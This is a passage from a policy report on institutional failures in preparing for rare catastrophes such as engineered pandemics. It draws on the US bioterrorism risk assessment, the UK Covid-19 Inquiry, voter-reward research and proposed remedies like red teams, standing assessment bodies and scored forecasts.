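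| 11:00 | One hour on base rates, averaging and calibration | Under an hour of such training helped forecasters in the study by Chang and colleagues |
| 12:00 | Teams of five compare reasons, then each person privately revises the estimate | Mellers and colleagues found that teams improved accuracy |
| 13:45 | A premortem on a plan that the office really has, followed by two reasons why the leading view may be wrong | Reduces confidence in weak plans, and a short list avoids the backfire effect |
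| 14:45 | A 90-minute exercise with assigned roles, a pause halfway, and an ending that may be a false alarm | Reveals gaps in authority and timing |
| 16:15 | Everyone writes the estimate again and names any new fact behind a change | Measures whether the story inflated it |
| 16:35 | The group gives each gap to a named person, with a date | Otherwise the exercise may change nothing |

For the hour on calibration, an office can use a free game from Open Philanthropy, a funder that trains its staff to make forecasts, instead of writing its own questions. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes the game. The programme leaves out analysis of competing hypotheses because of its poor test results. It teaches the names of biases only as far as people need them to understand their feedback. During the premortem, officials may use an AI model to suggest reasons for failure that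 the team has missed, but only after everyone has finished writing.

No one has tested this combination, so an office that adopts it should find out whether it works. It could train a random half of its staff in spring and the rest in autumn, and give everyone an unannounced case in between. If the effect is as large as the one in the French study, though, the office would need about 200 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few offices that deal with biological risk are that big, so several governments would have to use the same case and pool their results.

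## Organising institutions to keep rare risks in view

Well-informed people can still fail to act on a risk. Northern Ireland's Department of Health warned in its 2018–19 risk register that inadequate planning might leave health and social care unable to cope with an emergency. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that the department did too little about this before the pandemic. The inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources. Training on cognitive bias would not have helped the officials much, because they had already identified the danger.

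### What officials blame

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews conducted from late 2019 through 2020 with 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from companies and civil society groups. Most thought existing arrangements for catastrophic risks were inadequate, and several expected governments to improve them only after a disaster. In late 2019, one government adviser feared that the world would prepare for pandemics after the event, as the United States had for terrorism.

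The interviewees mostly blamed the conditions they worked in. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as unpredictable. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have no time for anything but the next task. Unfamiliar language was another obstacle. When a health ministry asks for money for "preparedness", the treasury will ask what the word means and what the return is, and there is no standard answer. One person thought the term "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" would sound more familiar.

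Nathan and Hyams list no new obstacles at the individual level. This is weak evidence that individual errors don't matter, because people are poor judges of their own biases and may prefer to blame the system. Nathan and Hyams also found their interviewees through trusted contacts, and say the sample is too small to support general claims. But other researchers have used much better data to test one of the explanations, that politicians gain little from preventing disasters.

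### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters, about 16 times the $195 million a year it spent preparing for them.

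Voters rewarded relief spending. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term.

Yet the preparedness money seems to have been well spent. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over all later years, after discounting. Their standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first figure, so the return is uncertain but probably exceeds the cost. The estimated return is also an average, so the next project might do less good than those already funded.

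Healy and Malhotra found more evidence that voters were rewarding benefits to individuals than that they were short-sighted. Only relief paid directly to individuals, such as money for farmers who had lost crops, won votes, while shared benefits such as clearing debris did not. Biological safeguards would therefore win few votes, because nearly all their benefits are shared. Screening DNA orders, for example, pays nobody directly, and the people it saves will never know that it did.

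The public may be more interested in preparedness than legislators assume, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study. Another study, reported in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), attributed opposition to such spending to a lack of information about the benefits of preparedness, rather than a lack of experience with disasters. These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because voters may support a policy without rewarding the politician who funds it.

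### The American bioterrorism assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years, to guide spending on biodefence. The first assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as the choice of a target, and computer models estimated the harm.

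The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the result. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), identified mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who sat on the review committee, explain in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that the disease models needed inputs nobody had measured, so the output looked much more precise than it was.

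The committee's most important criticism was that the assessment treated terrorists like earthquakes, even though terrorists can change their plans in response to defences. Suppose experts think attackers would choose route A 80% of the time and route B 20% of the time, and that an attack by either route would kill 1,000 people. Closing route A would prevent 80% of the expected deaths if those percentages were fixed, but none if the attackers switched to route B.

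Parnell and colleagues use the attacks of 11 September 2001 to illustrate the problem. Experts using the department's method would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of planes as the weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is only partly convincing, because any detailed scenario has a small probability and a sound assessment adds up all the scenarios. The method's more serious fault was that the probabilities stayed the same whatever the government did, so the assessment was a poor guide to choosing defences.

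The committee preferred models that calculate which actions would best serve an attacker's goals, given the defences in place. These models can overestimate attackers' skill, since most terrorist attempts to use biological agents have failed or stayed small. Parnell and colleagues sensibly suggest using several models.

It is not clear how much the Department of Homeland Security learned. It promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", which left it free to decide which ones qualified. It had already produced its 2008 assessment, and Parnell and colleagues thought the changes did not answer their criticisms of the method. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, was still asking the department for more specific guidance on how officials should use these assessments.

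### The British risk register and the wrong pandemic

The British government has assessed national risks since 2005, and in 2019 many people at home and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic. By June 2023 Covid-19 had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths there.

Before the pandemic, the national assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious disease in people: a flu pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of a new disease. The public version of the register in 2017 put the possible death toll from the smaller outbreak at up to 100. Neither scenario described a new virus other than flu that spread as widely as pandemic flu.

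Hallett concludes that the United Kingdom "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She criticises planners for giving almost no attention to alternatives to flu, but accepts that flu was, and still is, the biggest predictable threat of this kind and that giving it priority was understandable. Past outbreaks gave planners reason to focus on flu. Her report lists six respiratory pandemics between 1889 and 2009 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Five were flu, and the other may have been. The two earlier outbreaks of severe coronavirus disease, SARS and MERS, had each killed fewer than 1,000 people.

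In 2010 Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response to the previous year's swine flu, warned that people might mistake a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for a prediction, but the government went on using such scenarios. Planners also treated widespread illness and death as inevitable and concentrated on coping with them, so the country had no test-and-trace system that it could expand quickly.

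The 2014 and 2016 assessments left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. This cut-off would not have excluded the lone-attacker epidemic in Righetti's model, which he estimates is about 150 times more likely than that, even without help from AI. But because the cut-off ignores the size of the loss, it would exclude a 1 in 25,000 chance of 10 million deaths (400 expected deaths) while keeping a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 deaths (0.1 expected deaths).

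Hallett also blames groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to agree without testing its assumptions. She found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did too little to challenge it. Civil Service World reports that the former ministers David Cameron, George Osborne and Oliver Letwin mentioned groupthink as part of the problem, but other senior figures did not. Groupthink is hard to diagnose afterwards, because experts who agree for good reasons look much like experts who agree out of habit. The history of flu pandemics might have led people who thought independently to the same consensus. An inquiry can more easily establish whether anyone had the job of arguing against that consensus.

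Some things have changed. In January 2021 the government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of its National Security Risk Assessment, and in 2022 the government produced a new edition of the assessment. The public register of August 2023 covered pandemics in general instead of only flu, and put the chance of one within five years at 5% to 25%. Hallett gave the UK's four governments six months to answer her recommendations and published an update on their replies in January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. The UK government ran a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025.

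The register still treats AI and biological risks separately. The 2023 edition listed biological attacks under terrorism and described AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that can make various emergencies more likely or more harmful. The 2025 edition focused on sudden emergencies, and that July the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks, including AI. An epidemic that somebody starts with help from AI therefore falls under three headings, and the public documents give no separate probability for it. Ministers could ask for a scenario that combines the three and make a named official responsible for it.

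### Panic and neglect

Governments tend to spend heavily after a disaster and then cut back as memories fade. US federal grants to help states and cities prepare for health emergencies rose from less than $100 million in 2001 to $940 million in 2002, after the anthrax letters. By 2020 they had fallen to about $675 million, a cut of roughly half after inflation.

Some of that fall may have been reasonable, because states only have to set up laboratories and buy some equipment once. But the lack of a mass-casualty attack did not justify much of it. Suppose an official in 2002 thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, an average of 0.55%. After 18 years without an attack, her average should have fallen only to about 0.51%.

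Panic about one danger can also cause neglect of another. Healy and Malhotra found that federal preparedness spending more than doubled after the attacks of September 2001, from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 in the three years before the 2004 election. All of the increase came from grants to fire departments, mostly related to terrorism. Other preparedness spending fell from $1.59 to $0.53 per person over the same period, shortly before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

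The pattern seems to have continued since Covid-19. In 2022 the White House asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. The White House also left its outbreak office empty until Ebola spread in 2026. Robertson, writing about the British inquiry, warns that a later drive for efficiency could undo a new system for resilience.

A government can reasonably spend more after a disaster, since the disaster may reveal unknown weaknesses. But the government neglects the risk if it later cuts that spending without evidence that the risk has fallen or that the money is achieving little.

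### What each remedy would have changed

Reformers have proposed many ways to organise this work better, but there is little direct evidence that these work. In *What Can Public Health Administration Learn from the Decision-Making Processes during COVID-19?* (2023), Joyce, Risely and colleagues say they know of no trial of an organisation-wide process for reducing bias in public health administration. They think such processes could help, partly because companies use them widely, but wide use doesn't show that they work. The table therefore relies on judgement about what each remedy would have done in the American and British cases.

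| Remedy | American bioterrorism assessment | British pandemic planning |
|---|---|---|
| Standing assessment body | Might have found the mathematical mistakes before officials used the results | Might have demanded scenarios other than flu, unless its members were the same flu specialists |
| Independent red team, whose job is to attack the plan | Would probably have asked what attackers would do after a defence went in | Would probably have asked what would happen if the next pandemic was not flu |
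| Outside evaluators | Found the main faults, but could not make the department correct them | Came only in 2021, and might have exposed the narrow scenarios years earlier |
| Published forecasts | Would have let more people check the method, though some details had to stay secret | Would have helped only if they had included a range, since the figure of 100 deaths was already public |
| Protected budget | Would have done nothing for the model, and might have locked in spending based on a faulty ranking | Might have let Northern Ireland act on its own warning |
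| Scheduled reviews | Already took place every two years, but kept the same basic method | Might have replaced the 2011 pandemic strategy before Covid-19 |

Red teams look like the best value, because they are cheap and would have targeted the central mistake in both cases. But a department can ignore them, much like the British government kept its worst-case scenarios after Hine's warning. Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of every emergency exercise and an action plan within six. The same deadlines would suit a red team's criticisms, and the department would publish its reason for rejecting any of them.

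A standing body has more authority, but the departments and companies it assesses may capture it, because it needs their data and its best-qualified staff may hope to work for them. SecureBio has complained that AI developers often decide what outside testers may examine. Legal powers to demand information and fixed terms for members would help. Joyce and colleagues note that people who have worked together for some time tend to think alike, although replacing them too often damages trust.

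Johnson would have courts act as the outside check when an agency's own research might cause a catastrophe, because judges have no stake in the experiment. American law now mostly prevents such lawsuits, and compensation afterwards is useless if the harm is irreversible. His proposal could suit a government laboratory that wants to do risky work on viruses, but not a bioterrorism assessment, because a court cannot order terrorists to stop and few people outside government would know enough about a secret assessment to challenge it.

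Bodies that look for threats also have a reason to exaggerate them, because a catastrophe office that keeps reporting little danger may lose its budget. The National Research Council's committee had no budget to defend, but its 2008 report still called a biological attack "arguably the most important homeland security challenge of our era" and said that bioengineering was available "even to deranged individuals". No such individual has caused a pandemic in the 18 years since, but this doesn't show that the committee was wrong, because it gave no probability that anyone could check. The committee had criticised the department for false precision, but its own vague warning is no easier to use.

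Suppose a British office of this kind costs £10 million a year and the government values each life saved at £2 million. The office must then prevent five expected deaths a year to pay for itself. Righetti's median estimate of 2,000 deaths a year worldwide, before AI adds substantial help, implies about 17 in the United Kingdom if deaths are in proportion to population. The office would have to remove about 30% of the risk from lone attackers, which seems unlikely. If the mean is closer to 9,000, it would need to remove only about 7%. A body that covers all large emergencies, as Hallett proposes, is much easier to justify because its staff can also work on floods and natural pandemics.

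A protected budget makes it harder to cut useful work in quiet years, but it also protects waste. With one, the BioWatch air monitors could have kept their funding through every false alarm. A government could instead protect the total for five years and use reviews to decide how to move money within it. Hallett wants a full reassessment of the emergency strategy at least every three years. That is too slow for AI, so a major change in what models can do should also trigger a review. Johnson describes how the American government, which had no such rule, upgraded its particle collider and extended the programme without a new safety assessment.

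### Judging an institution before the catastrophe

Ministers cannot judge an office that watches for engineered pandemics by counting those pandemics, because many years would probably pass without one even if the office were useless. They need measures of its performance that give results sooner.

Scored forecasts are the easiest to collect. The office could forecast whether the next laboratory trial will find that AI helps novices, or how many test orders will get past DNA suppliers. Someone outside the office should choose the questions, because the office might pick easy ones. If the office gives 50 separate events a 10% chance each and is well calibrated, the chance that ten or more will happen is only about 2%. Fifty forecasts are enough to reveal a large error, but too few to reveal a small one.

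Before each major decision, the office should also write down its reasons, its estimate and the evidence that would change its mind. A reviewer can then judge the decision by what the office knew at the time, which is fairer than judging it by what happened next. The record would also show whether anyone asked for a probability, which nobody did before the swine flu programme of 1976.

When a government or company has promised to act on certain evidence, an auditor can check whether it did. The auditor should count late action as a failure. The audit should also cover promises to relax measures, because a government that tightens rules after every bad result but never loosens them after good ones is breaking its commitment to sceptics.

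Institutions should record both false alarms and misses. Misses can include events smaller than a catastrophe, such as a laboratory accident that nobody expected or an AI ability that arrived years earlier than expected. Forecasters have already made both kinds of mistake, underestimating AI on a virology test and overestimating it in the Active Site trial.

Suppose two offices each face four real problems in a year. The cautious office issues 12 warnings, nine of them false, and misses one problem. The relaxed office issues three warnings, one of them false, and misses two problems. If a false alarm costs £2 million and a miss costs £50 million, the cautious office's mistakes cost £68 million and the relaxed office's cost £102 million. If a false alarm instead costs £10 million because it halts useful research, the relaxed office does better, with mistakes costing £110 million compared with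 £140 million for the cautious office.

An office that issues warnings should report both its misses and its false alarms, because it could avoid misses by warning about everything and avoid false alarms by never warning. The national auditor should keep the record, because an office that scored itself could leave out its most embarrassing warnings.
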